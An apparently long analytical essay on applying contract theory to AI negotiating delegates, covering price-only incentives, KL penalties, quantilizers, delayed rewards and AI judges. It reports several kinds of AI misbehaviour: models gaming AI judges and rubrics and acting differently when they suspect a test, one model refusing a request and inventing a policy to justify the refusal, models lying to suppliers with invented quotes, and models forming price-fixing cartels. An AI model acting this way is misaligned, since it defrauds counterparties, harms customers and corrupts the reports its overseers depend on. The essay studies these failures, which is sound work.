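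Another problem is that models may recognize the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, ranked 12th. The model remembered details from the benchmark's research paper, suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and took customers' complaints for exam questions. It also placed small orders and haggled weakly. A model that believes its suppliers are fictional might lie to them more freely than to real ones, or it might behave better because it thinks someone is watching.

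### Collusion among agents

When sellers agree to keep prices high, customers outside the agreement pay more. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 at one point recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its rivals, which was bad faith toward them but may have helped customers if it restarted competition.

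Anthropic tested collusion more directly in August 2026. Three to eight agents sold the same product. Each paid a wholesale cost of 10 and was told to maximize its own profit. Customers in such a game buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down toward 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on price floors by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they watched a public board of listings and matched one another's prices to the penny.

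Matching prices alone would not prove collusion, because competitors also charge the same price once competition has driven it down to cost. The agreed price floors are stronger evidence. They are also easier for a court to deal with, because competition law generally forbids agreeing on prices but not independently following a rival.

A cartel moves money from customers to sellers and also destroys value. Suppose 100 customers would buy at $11, but only 60 at the cartel's price of $15. Those 60 pay the sellers $240 more in total. The other 40 go without something they valued at more than it cost to supply. If their valuations are spread evenly between $11 and $15, they lose $80 and the sellers lose $40 of profit on the missed sales, a total loss of $120.

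The food company's delegate might ask three box suppliers for quotes and get similar prices because the suppliers' agents have learned to match one another. The company could also contribute to the same kind of harm if its agent and those of other large buyers all hold their offers to a small supplier at the same low price.

### What scale adds

The cost of a human buyer's time has often protected small suppliers from negotiation. If a supplier sells a company $20,000 of goods a year, and a negotiation might save 1.5%, or $300, but would take $500 of a buyer's time, the company will leave the supplier alone, much as Walmart once left many of its small suppliers on standard terms. A delegate that can negotiate for less than a dollar makes all of these contracts worth reopening.

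The delegate also does not get tired or embarrassed. In the refund test, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages about one train fare, where a person would probably have stopped earlier out of shame or boredom. Many limits on hard bargaining have never needed writing down because people find it unpleasant to exceed them. A delegate may have learned some of this restraint from human writing, but the lies in Vending-Bench suggest that a strong goal can override it.

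If many buyers use the same delegate, their suppliers can no longer make up for hard customers with easy ones. A box supplier that earns 3 cents a box from each of ten equal customers can survive if one of them takes 2 cents of that, because its average profit falls only to 2.8 cents a box. If all ten use the same tactic successfully, its profit falls to 1 cent a box.

Errors also stop averaging out when one model replaces many human buyers. Suppose each of 1,000 human buyers has an independent 5% chance of pushing a different fragile supplier into bankruptcy. About 50 suppliers will fail, usually between 36 and 64. If one model makes all 1,000 decisions in the same way, there might instead be a 5% chance that every supplier fails, and otherwise none would. The expected number is still 50, but a region that could absorb 50 closures might not cope with 1,000.

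Real delegates would not be quite so uniform. Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents working from the same model independently gave part of their project the same name, but it expects agents in real use to vary more because their instructions and histories will differ. Uniformity also has an advantage, because a developer that discovers its model invents quotes can correct the behavior in every negotiation, whereas a large retailer would have to retrain hundreds of human buyers.

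### Representation for people who had none

Cheap AI negotiators also help the weaker side, such as a tenant, a job applicant or a small box supplier, who could rarely afford the professional negotiators that large companies could always hire. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT competition, told the Financial Times that powerful models could give these people skills they had never had access to, as Colliander reports. She added that the gap could widen if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

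GPT-6 Sol reached 93% of GPT-6 Astra's Vending-Bench balance, and its computing fees for a simulated year were $104, compared with $810 for Astra. If other kinds of bargaining follow the same pattern, a small firm could get results close to those of the best available agent for about an eighth of the price. But GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and Astra didn't, so the cheaper model may be a worse choice for a firm that needs people to trust it.

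When both sides have good agents, their efforts may cancel out, as they do in Rubinstein's model when buyer and seller are equally patient, leaving the price roughly where it would have been anyway. But both sides still lose the surplus from any deal that fails. The price-trained buyer described earlier reached a deal with a strong seller in 75% of negotiations, compared with 91% for an untrained buyer. With 12 cents of surplus in each box, the two sides' combined gain averages 9 cents per box instead of about 11. Two hard bargainers who fail this often could split the gains evenly and both be worse off than two mild ones.

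A better agent for the supplier doesn't necessarily protect the workers at its plant either. It might defend the supplier's profit, which would leave more money for wages and maintenance. But longer shifts might also be the easiest way to reach a deal both firms like. The workers could use their own agents to bargain over pay, but an agent can do little for someone who has no alternative job.

### Existing limits on hard bargaining

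Some laws already restrict what a powerful buyer may do to its suppliers. The European Union's 2019 directive on unfair trading practices covers food and farm products and protects suppliers from buyers in a larger size class. It generally requires buyers to pay for perishable goods within 30 days of delivery. It also prohibits cancelling perishable orders at short notice, changing a contract unilaterally and retaliating against a supplier that complains. Buyers may return unsold goods or charge for promotion only if the contract clearly allows it.

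Since 2010, the United Kingdom's Groceries Supply Code of Practice has required the largest supermarkets to deal fairly with suppliers, pay them without delay and give reasonable notice before dropping them. In 2016, the Groceries Code Adjudicator, who enforces the code, found that the supermarket Tesco had knowingly delayed payments to suppliers, in some cases for more than a year, to improve its own financial position. Internal emails showed staff holding back money to meet profit-margin targets. Multitask theory predicts this kind of conduct when a company measures margins and nobody measures how it treats suppliers.

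Both sets of rules concern conduct and leave the price to bargaining. Spain goes further and requires buyers in its food chain to pay at least the supplier's cost of production. None of these rules would protect the box supplier, since they cover food and not its packaging. The food company's delegate could therefore face strict limits when it buys tomatoes and very few when it buys the boxes for them.

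General law sets some limits on lying. In 1952, the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had invented a higher offer from someone else. The American Bar Association's model rules similarly bar lawyers from making a false statement of material fact to the other side, but the official commentary does not ordinarily treat a claim about what a client would accept as such a fact. A lawyer could therefore usually say "I can go no higher" when that was false, but could not send an invented price list like Opus 5.5's.

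In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate matters such as the price of goods, customer service disputes and salary offers. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) describes the aim as learning how lawyers defend a client without crushing the opposing party. According to Colliander, Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The reports rely on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

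Lawyers are a useful model because they must combine loyalty to a client with duties to other people. But their rules fit disputes between two represented sides better than contracts that harm a third party. A lawyer must refuse to help a client commit fraud but may negotiate a lawful 45-cent price without asking how the box plant will meet it.

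## Weakening the pressure on price

An employer can weaken an incentive by paying less for each unit of measured work. Reducing an AI delegate's reward in the same way may change nothing. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at the same task. GRPO subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. If two practice deals save 3 and 5 cents, their rewards become −1 and +1. If the developer halves both rewards, they still become −1 and +1, and the model learns the same thing.

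Weakening a delegate's pressure on price therefore requires changing something other than the size of its reward. The principal can set a target price or have the delegate choose at random among good offers. The developer can train the delegate to stay close to its earlier behavior or stop training early.

### A target price

The food company could tell its delegate to get the box for 47 cents and then stop bargaining. In training, the developer can get the same effect by capping the reward. If last year's price was 50 cents, the reward would be

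min(cents saved, 3)

A price of 45 with the lighter board now scores the same as 47 with the sturdy box, so the delegate's choice depends on whatever else it values. Even a slight concern for quality will make it choose the sturdy box.

The target has to be achievable with the right product. The supplier won't sell the sturdy box for less than 44 cents, but it would sell the lighter one for 42 because that box costs 2 cents less to make. If the company sets a target of 43, only the lighter box can meet it, and the target does as much harm as an order to minimize the price.

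Economists call this satisficing, or settling for a result that is good enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary *New paper* (2015) mentions the obvious objection that maximizing can be a very effective way to satisfice. Because the target doesn't limit the methods a delegate uses, one that isn't sure of getting 47 cents might open at 20 and invent rival quotes to be safe.

A developer can also lower the weight on price if the reward contains another term. Suppose the reward is 6q − p, where the weight on quality is half its true value of 12. Halving the weight on price gives 6q − 0.5p, which ranks deals in the same order as the correct score, 12q − p.

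### A penalty on changed behavior

Developers often train a model to maximize

**average reward − β·KL**

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's behavior has moved from its starting point. If the starting model takes an action y with probability Q(y), and the trained model takes it with probability P(y), then

KL = Σ P(y)·log(P(y)/Q(y))

This is zero if the two models behave identically and large if the trained model often does things the starting model almost never did. The number β sets how heavily such changes are penalized, so a high β means weak pressure from the reward.

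The best policy under this penalty has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives by setting the derivative of the objective to zero:

P(y) ∝ Q(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

Here R(y) is the reward for action y. The trained model keeps the starting model's probabilities but shifts them toward actions with higher reward. *GARDO* (2025) writes the same result as odds. For any two actions, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β).

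Suppose the starting delegate buys the sturdy box at last year's 50 cents in 60% of practice deals, gets it for 47 in 38%, and takes the lighter box at 45 in the other 2%. The reward is the number of cents saved. The buyer's true gain, after counting damaged goods, is 6 cents for the first outcome, 9 for the second and 6 for the third.

| β | Sturdy box at 47 | Lighter box at 45 | Average price | Buyer's true gain |
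|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38% | 2% | 48.8 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 51% | 4% | 48.3 | 7.5 |
| 1.3 | 71% | 17% | 47.0 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 74% | 45.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.25 | 1% | 99% | 45.0 | 6.0 |

The price falls with each row of the table, while the true gain peaks near β = 1.3, much as the net value did in Baker's model. At β = 0.25, training leaves the company worse off than no training would. A developer who sees only the prices can't tell where the gain peaks.

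Even the best β falls well short of 9. The penalty applies to every departure from the starting behavior, whether it is better bargaining or worse board terms. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that the penalty controls how far a language model moves but not in which direction.

### Evidence on whether the penalty works

In some experiments the penalty has prevented a collapse. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems the models solved.

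| Model size and grader | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, AI judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, AI judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, fixed rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, fixed rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |

Without a penalty, models learned to fool the AI judge, for example with stray brackets and formatting tags. The penalty greatly helped the larger model in that setting. When a fixed rule checked the answers, the penalty was useless or harmful, and some developers have dropped it for such tasks. A price is as easy to check as a sum, but a good price can still come with a bad box, so a reward for price needs protection that a reward for correct sums doesn't.

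Ackermann and colleagues got better results in all four cases with a different penalty, which steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the model would greatly change its reward. They argue that a proxy is more often wrong at such peaks. It is unclear whether this penalty would help with boxes, because thinner board lowers the price smoothly and reliably.

Other results are less encouraging. Liu and colleagues saw no improvement in performance from a KL penalty in their study of AI judges and left it out by default. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that a β of 0.005 moderately reduced a collapse in one small model. That value can't be compared with those in the packaging example because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards.

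The penalty can also be small for a change that matters a great deal. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyzes a common version that adds up the penalty for change over every word or word fragment a model writes. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model can raise it with the least penalty by changing the answer and leaving the rest alone. A purchasing delegate could likewise keep writing courteous emails, and even careful remarks about damp warehouses, and change only the box named in the order.

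*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in conversations. A model playing a teacher received more reward when a simulated student replied cheerfully. The researchers set a fixed limit on KL for the whole conversation. The model used most of that KL early on to switch to saying nothing, and staying silent then added almost no KL. The student also said nothing, which counted as a neutral reply and scored better than risking an unhappy one.

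An AI judge preferred the original model's conversations to those of the model with the looser limit 89% of the time. It preferred the conversations of the model with the tighter limit to those of the looser-limit model 82% of the time. Reducing the pressure therefore reduced the damage, but the tighter-limit model's conversations were still worse than the original model's.

Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the starting model, which had learned to imitate human writing. An imitator always assigns some small probability to simple behavior that no person would choose, and training can then exploit that probability. The researchers suggest a more cautious imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but nobody yet knows a practical way to build one.

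The size of the proxy's possible errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as the true value plus an error. If extreme errors are common enough, a model can get an enormous average reward by rarely exploiting them, with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement. Capping the reward prevents this. A price reward is already capped because the price of a box can't fall below zero.

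Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty can raise the true value without limit if extreme errors are rare and unrelated to the true value. Their result doesn't cover the packaging contract, because the largest discounts there come from the worst boxes, so the errors are related to the true value.

### Stopping the training early

A developer can also stop training before the price reward does harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for deciding when to stop. The experiments optimized imperfect proxies in thousands of small artificial environments, and in 19.3% of them the true reward rose and then fell.

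Their rule compares the latest gain in the proxy with the amount of behavior that had to change to produce it. Training should stop when

gain in proxy / change in behavior < sin θ × (the largest possible gain per unit of change)

The angle θ is the developer's upper estimate of the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and it resembles the angle in Gibbons's formula. If θ is 10 degrees, training can continue until the rate of gain drops to 17% of the largest possible rate. If θ is 72 degrees, as in the example of searching and squeezing, training has to stop as soon as the rate drops below 95%, which leaves little time to learn anything.

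The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment. But it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any plausible true reward might fall. If the developer's estimate of θ is too low, the protection can fail completely.

A developer of purchasing delegates could do better by paying experts to value everything, including the board, in a few hundred practice deals. It could keep training on price until the experts' valuations began to fall. The price-trained buyer described earlier had neither this check nor a KL penalty, so its results can't show how much of its bargaining skill it would have kept with either one.

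### Choosing at random among good offers

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a different way to limit optimization, which she called a quantilizer. It starts from a base policy, which is a source of ordinary actions, such as the deals experienced buyers would make. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random.

Suppose the base policy ruins a supplier in 0.1% of deals, or 1 in 1,000, by pushing the price too low. With q = 5%, the quantilizer keeps the 50 cheapest of 1,000 deals, and the ruinous one will probably be among them. The chance of picking it is then 1 in 50, or 2%. A delegate that always took the lowest price might pick it every time.

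A quantilizer makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's, including harm that nobody anticipated. MIRI's summary gives this bound as 10 times for q = 10% and 100 times for q = 1%.

In the earlier table of KL penalties, the starting delegate took the lighter box in 2% of deals. A quantilizer with q = 40% would keep those deals and the 38% in which the starting delegate got the sturdy box for 47 cents, so it would take the lighter box 5% of the time. The buyer's true gain would average 8.85 cents, compared with 8.1 under the best β. This works because the starting delegate rarely produces the bad outcome, even though that outcome scores highest. With q = 2%, the quantilizer would take the lighter box every time.

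A company could try this without any retraining. The delegate would draft a hundred complete plans for the negotiation, estimate the price each would achieve, and follow one of the best forty at random. It would have to choose among whole plans, because applying q = 5% separately to each of three messages could make a harmful sequence 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, times as likely.

The bound also applies to each deal separately. A company that renews 100 contracts at a 2% risk should expect to ruin two suppliers, while the base policy would ruin one supplier in every ten rounds of 100 renewals. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

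Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the score can overstate the true value but not greatly understate it. A price score fits this condition fairly well, because most of what it leaves out is harm. If the score might miss large benefits, such as a better design for the box, Carey found that either plain imitation or full optimization gives a better guarantee than quantilization.

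He also tested quantilizers on two simple control tasks and a pinball game. They beat full optimization in all three, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in only one. In the other two, imitation, which ignores the score, did slightly better.

### A delegate that behaves well without pressure

The home contractor's fixed wage worked because he was willing to do careful work without a bonus. Weakening the pressure on price likewise requires an AI delegate that already negotiates carefully without being rewarded for it, because every method that keeps the delegate near its starting behavior also preserves its faults.

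Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, state this exactly for the KL penalty. If a checker accepts some wrong answers, the best policy under the penalty gives more accepted answers, but for each question the share of accepted answers that are wrong is the same as before training. By the same logic, if two boxes each cost 47 cents and the starting delegate picks the weaker one as often as the stronger one, it will still do so after training, at any β.

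Real training can improve or worsen the outcome compared with that. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on multiplication with a checker that also accepted certain wrong answers. At the start, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was acceptable for only one question, training cut the share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was acceptable for every question, the share averaged 16.0%, and it rose far higher with faster training. Accepting a worse product for a discount works with nearly every supplier, so training would be more likely to strengthen this fault.

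A quantilizer's bound is useless if its base policy is bad. If ordinary buyers ruin suppliers in 10% of deals, then q = 5% bounds the chance of ruin at 200%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution is supposed to come from.

Each of the food company's options has a drawback. A delegate trained on the company's own purchasing records would learn how managers treated suppliers, including the ones they treated badly. A general-purpose model may be considerate, but some such models lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench. Last year's delegate is a poor choice if the developer had already trained it on price.

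Repeated updates cause a related problem. Suppose a developer trains a delegate with β = 5 over several rounds, using the result of each round as the starting point for the next. Ackermann and colleagues show that the best policy after i rounds is the same as after one round with a penalty of β/i. Ten rounds at β = 5 are therefore equivalent to one round at β = 0.5, where the delegate in the packaging example takes the lighter box in 74% of deals. Resetting the starting point often improved the results in their experiments, so it isn't always a mistake. But it removes the protection that the original β seemed to give.

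### What muting costs

A target of 47 cents leaves up to 3 cents a box, or $60,000 a year, with a supplier that would have accepted 44, although part of that money may be what keeps the supplier from cheating on the board. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind rejects limited optimization as a general safety measure for a similar reason. It expects a significant loss of performance, because the restriction weakens all of an agent's planning, not just the harmful plans. Ackermann and colleagues similarly note that a KL penalty slows training and limits how much a model can learn.

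Weakening the pressure on price can lose little if the pressure wasn't achieving much. A principal in Anthropic's book trial would have given up very little by leaving out the instructions to be ruthless. But against a strong seller, using an untrained buyer instead of a price-trained one would cost the food company about $54,000 a year.

Suppliers can also exploit muting. A supplier that learns the delegate will stop at 47 has no reason to offer 46. The company can keep the target secret and base it on rival quotes, but a supplier with a good AI delegate may infer it from a few years of renewals. Muting is therefore safest where the supplier faces real competition or the company has a good idea of the supplier's costs.

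A developer that weakens its delegates' pressure on price may lose customers even when its delegates are the better product. In the table of penalties, the delegate with β = 1.3 cuts the price by 6%, and the one with β = 0.25 cuts it by 10%. After accounting for damaged goods, the first is worth about $42,000 a year more to the food company. But a buyer comparing advertised savings will choose the second, and the developer of the first will be under pressure to lower β.

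### Muting compared with adding terms to the score

If the company knows what it is neglecting and can value it even roughly, adding a term for it to the reward is usually better. Suppose the reward in the packaging example deducts 3 cents for the lighter board, although the true damage is 5. Even at β = 0.25, the delegate gets the sturdy box for 47 cents in 99.9% of deals, and the buyer gains the full 9 cents. Any deduction above 2 cents would work, but with a deduction of 1 cent the delegate would still take the lighter box in 74% of deals.

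New terms can also deal with faults that nobody predicted, if the faults are visible during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read samples of output from another model in training. The reader wrote a penalty for any bad behavior it found that the reward seemed to encourage. In counseling and creative writing, this allowed longer training and gave better results than the original reward alone. Such a reader could catch a purchasing delegate that insults suppliers or lies about its budget, but not one that buys weak board, because the conversation wouldn't show that the boxes collapsed in July.

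A quality term can fail under strong pressure if it relies on an AI's opinion. In Liu and colleagues' study of AI judges, one model learned to refuse a request, invent a policy that forbade it, and then praise its own refusal. Its answers beat those of a much stronger model about 90% of the time in a creative-writing test judged by another AI. A delegate might similarly learn to write glowing assessments of lighter board. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers need both a better reward and weaker optimization, because weaker optimization can't repair an unreliable reward and even a better reward fails under unlimited optimization.

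Muting the price incentive works better than adding measures where the neglected things are too many or too vague to list, and where one bad deal could do lasting damage. The supplier's goodwill is the clearest case in the packaging contract. The company can't value it in cents, and a score for it would be easy to game, but the company can accept a price a cent or two above the lowest it could get. It can protect the strength of the board more directly, by writing a specification, testing the boxes and deducting the cost of failures. With those checks in place, it can press harder on price than it could with a negotiator that optimizes price alone.

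## Other contract-theory remedies and whether they carry over

Employers who can't measure everything have options besides weaker bonuses. They can divide the work differently, forbid certain actions, hold back part of the pay, give workers a share of the business, or let a supervisor judge the results. These remedies depend on different facts about people, so some suit an AI delegate much better than others.

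### Dividing the work

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend separating easily measured tasks from the rest. The food company could do this with two AI delegates, one to write the specification and test deliveries and the other to bargain over price. A second delegate costs only its computation, whereas a second purchasing manager needs a salary. The company can also have several delegates test the same boxes. In the 1991 model, sharing responsibility for a task is wasteful because the employer must compensate each person for the risk, but an AI doesn't need this compensation.

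However, the price delegate must have no power to change the specification, or it could still accept lighter board.

The quality delegate needs to know what quality is worth, because a delegate rewarded only for quality would keep asking for better boxes. In the earlier example, the best choice was q = 6. At q = 12 the surplus falls to zero, which is worse than the 11 that remained when a delegate minimized the price.

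Dividing the work between a price delegate and a quality delegate fails when the price delegate's own conduct lowers quality. If it bargains away the profit that keeps the supplier honest, the supplier has a reason to cheat on anything the specification doesn't cover. The quality delegate may catch some of the weak boxes, but it can't restore the supplier's profit or undo an insult from the price delegate.

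Some developers already divide the work of negotiation, though in a different way. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a system in which a fixed program makes every numerical decision and a language model only writes the messages, so a persuasive counterparty cannot talk the model into a bad price. But if the program's formula includes only price, the system will neglect quality just as a single delegate would.

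### Limits on what the delegate may do

Rauba and colleagues distinguish rules that restrict possible outcomes from rules that assign rewards. Restrictions work even on an agent that doesn't care about money, so they should suit AI well.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an employer can forbid an activity more easily than it can monitor how much time an agent spends on it. An office can ban personal phone calls, for example, but would struggle to limit them to 2% of working hours. In their model, an activity's value is a poor guide to whether the employer should ban it, because the agent may spend too much time on a valuable activity.

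For example, letting a price delegate change the shape of the box might occasionally save half the board, but the delegate would use the same freedom to accept lighter board in one contract after another. The company may do better to forbid design changes and have the delegate pass suppliers' suggestions to a manager.

Software can enforce fixed terms directly. The company's ordering system could reject every box except the sturdy one, whatever the delegate had agreed. Bans on tactics are harder to enforce. A written rule may not be enough, since Claude Opus 5 proposed price floors in Vending-Bench despite knowing the legal risk. A program could check every rival quote in the delegate's messages against the quotes the delegate had received, and block any message with a quote that didn't match. This would catch an invented price list, but not a vague, misleading hint about "other options".

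The company can also require a manager's approval for certain actions. Tomašev and colleagues propose stricter controls on irreversible actions, including sending an external email. Applied literally, this would require close control of nearly every step of a negotiation, so a company would probably require approval only for the final contract.

A spending threshold alone would miss the lighter box, because that box costs less. The company should also review unusually large discounts, as European authorities must do with abnormally low tenders. But the manager can catch the problem only if she sees what changed besides the price. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who must check long records of an AI's reasoning become a bottleneck and miss errors. Their framework is a proposal and provides no experimental evidence that such limits protect quality.

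### Rewards that wait for the results

The company could withhold a purchasing manager's bonus until the boxes had survived a damp season. This works only if she expects to collect the money and cares enough about next year's income. An AI model doesn't need this patience, because a developer can score a negotiation whenever the result arrives and then train the model on that score. But the developer has to wait until summer to learn from January's contracts, and by then it may have replaced the model.

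In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided the wait by simulating the outcome. They trained small language models as shopping advisers for simulated customers, who might want an 8K television but could not see which products had that feature. Some advisers learned from ratings customers gave at the end of the conversation, and others from ratings customers gave after finding out whether their purchase met their needs.

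Training on immediate ratings made customers happier with the conversation but made their purchases worse. In one example, the adviser falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two advisers. In the table, the true benefit is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

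| Result | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |

At the end of the conversation, people rated the two advisers almost equally, much as participants in Project Deal failed to notice weaker representation. Their later ratings differed greatly. This is good evidence that feedback after the outcome can remove a model's incentive to mislead its own principal. But the shoppers were playing assigned roles, and the outcome was only a statement about whether the product had the required feature. The advisers also did not bargain, so the study could not test whether delayed rewards protect quality when a delegate is under pressure to lower the price.

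A developer could similarly simulate a damp season after each practice contract. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation need not encourage deception, because they do not depend on what the adviser told the customer. But a purchasing delegate can exploit errors through its choice of product. If the simulation wrongly treats lighter board as safe, the delegate will learn to buy it.

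Real outcomes avoid that problem but arrive slowly. Two million boxes from one contract give an accurate failure rate but only one example of a good or bad negotiation. A developer with a thousand customers could learn much faster if those customers shared their delivery records. Even then, few contracts would show which suppliers help in a shortage.

### A stake in the outcome

Ownership gives a human agent, such as a franchisee, a reason to protect an asset's long-run value. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that ownership works best when the agent is not too averse to risk and the asset's value doesn't fluctuate much.

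Ownership has no clear meaning for an AI delegate, which doesn't spend money and loses nothing if the packaging contract goes badly. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that a reward changes an agent's behavior only if it affects what the agent can do or what it is trying to achieve. Giving the delegate shares would do neither, so by this argument ownership would not change how it negotiates.

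Promising money in the prompt doesn't seem to help much either. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave five models difficult questions from two tests, along with threats and promises that included a trillion-dollar tip. These had no meaningful overall effect on accuracy, although they changed results on some questions by up to 36 percentage points. A story about a mother's cancer treatment raised one model's score by about 10 points on one of the tests.

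Su likewise found that incentive wording had no detectable effect on success in 240 trials with two models (p = 0.62). Allocating more computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, but at 4.8 times the cost. Extra computing resources are more like better equipment for a worker than a stake in the outcome. Neither study involved bargaining, so a promise of money might still affect a delegate's tone or tactics.

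For Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the AI equivalent of ownership, or "selling the firm to the agent," would be giving an AI its principal's true values, which is the problem the designer was already trying to solve. They suggest the more modest step of rewarding the AI for some of the wider results of its work. For example, a system that tags photographs for a social network might also be rewarded for the network's growth and for avoiding bad publicity.

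The food company could similarly score its delegate on the total annual cost of packaging, including damaged goods and lost sales. This is a broader proxy than price, but many things besides the delegate's decisions affect it. A human manager would want extra pay for that uncertainty, while a model would need more examples to learn which of its decisions mattered. Longer shifts at the box plant would still improve the score if they made the boxes cheaper.

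The AI's developer can hold a real stake because it is a business that wants to make money. Suppose the food company pays the developer 10% of what it saves compared with last year's 50-cent boxes. The sturdy box at 47 cents earns the developer $6,000 a year, and the lighter one at 45 cents earns it $10,000. If the company deducts the cost of extra damage before calculating the fee, the sturdy box still earns $6,000 but the lighter one earns nothing. The developer then has a reason to train its delegate to avoid weak boxes, provided the two firms can agree on how to measure the damage.

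### Human and AI judges

A supervisor can reward good work that she could not have defined in advance. In the earlier purchasing example, a colleague's noisy assessment was more useful than an exact measure of price because it distinguished searching from squeezing. Such assessments rely on a judge who recognizes good work, reports it honestly and is hard to fool.

People are usually too slow to judge all of a model's training. The price-trained buyer described earlier learned from about 31,000 practice negotiations, and an expert who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 5,000 hours. Developers therefore often use another AI as the judge and give it a rubric, a list of criteria to check.

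A rubric for the packaging contract might cover whether the delegate's messages were polite, whether its rival quotes were genuine and whether the contract specifies what happens if boxes fail. This would make some previously unmeasured terms measurable at signing, but the judge still couldn't tell how the boxes would perform in July.

Some evidence suggests that AI judges can score negotiations consistently. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge negotiation dialogues during training. In a sample of 100 dialogues, those that GPT-4o-mini scored higher also tended to get higher scores from the stronger GPT-5.2. However, the two OpenAI models may share biases, and their similar scores don't show that the deals they rated highly would work well in practice.

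Training can also teach a model to exploit its judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions and compared the training judge's decisions with those of three stronger models. At each test, they examined the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. On medical questions, the share of this new credit that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a better one.

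Judges often gave credit when an answer met only one part of a criterion. A purchasing delegate might similarly get full credit for a contract that states the board's strength but not how to test it.

A better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the three stronger models the medical rubric, these judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of questions. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much longer.

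About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. The judge's score therefore has the same multitask problem. A delegate trained on a similar rubric might fill a contract with clauses about damp, inspection and warranties that give the buyer no useful rights.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges known biases, such as a preference for self-praising answers. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight cases. On a health benchmark, training with an unaltered judge raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the judge biased toward self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The researchers chose the biases and their size, so these results don't show how often ordinary judges cause such damage.

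The model tended to exploit a bias sooner when the favored behavior often accompanied good answers. Courtesy could cause this problem in negotiation, because good negotiators are often courteous. A judge that gave too much credit for polite wording might seem reliable early in training but later reward a courteous delegate that accepted bad terms.

AI-written rubrics have similar weaknesses. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples in which poor answers received full reward under a rubric that a language model had written directly from the question. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, with the best results when it omits 30–50% of them. This makes it harder for a model to exploit a single weakness in the rubric, but it doesn't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

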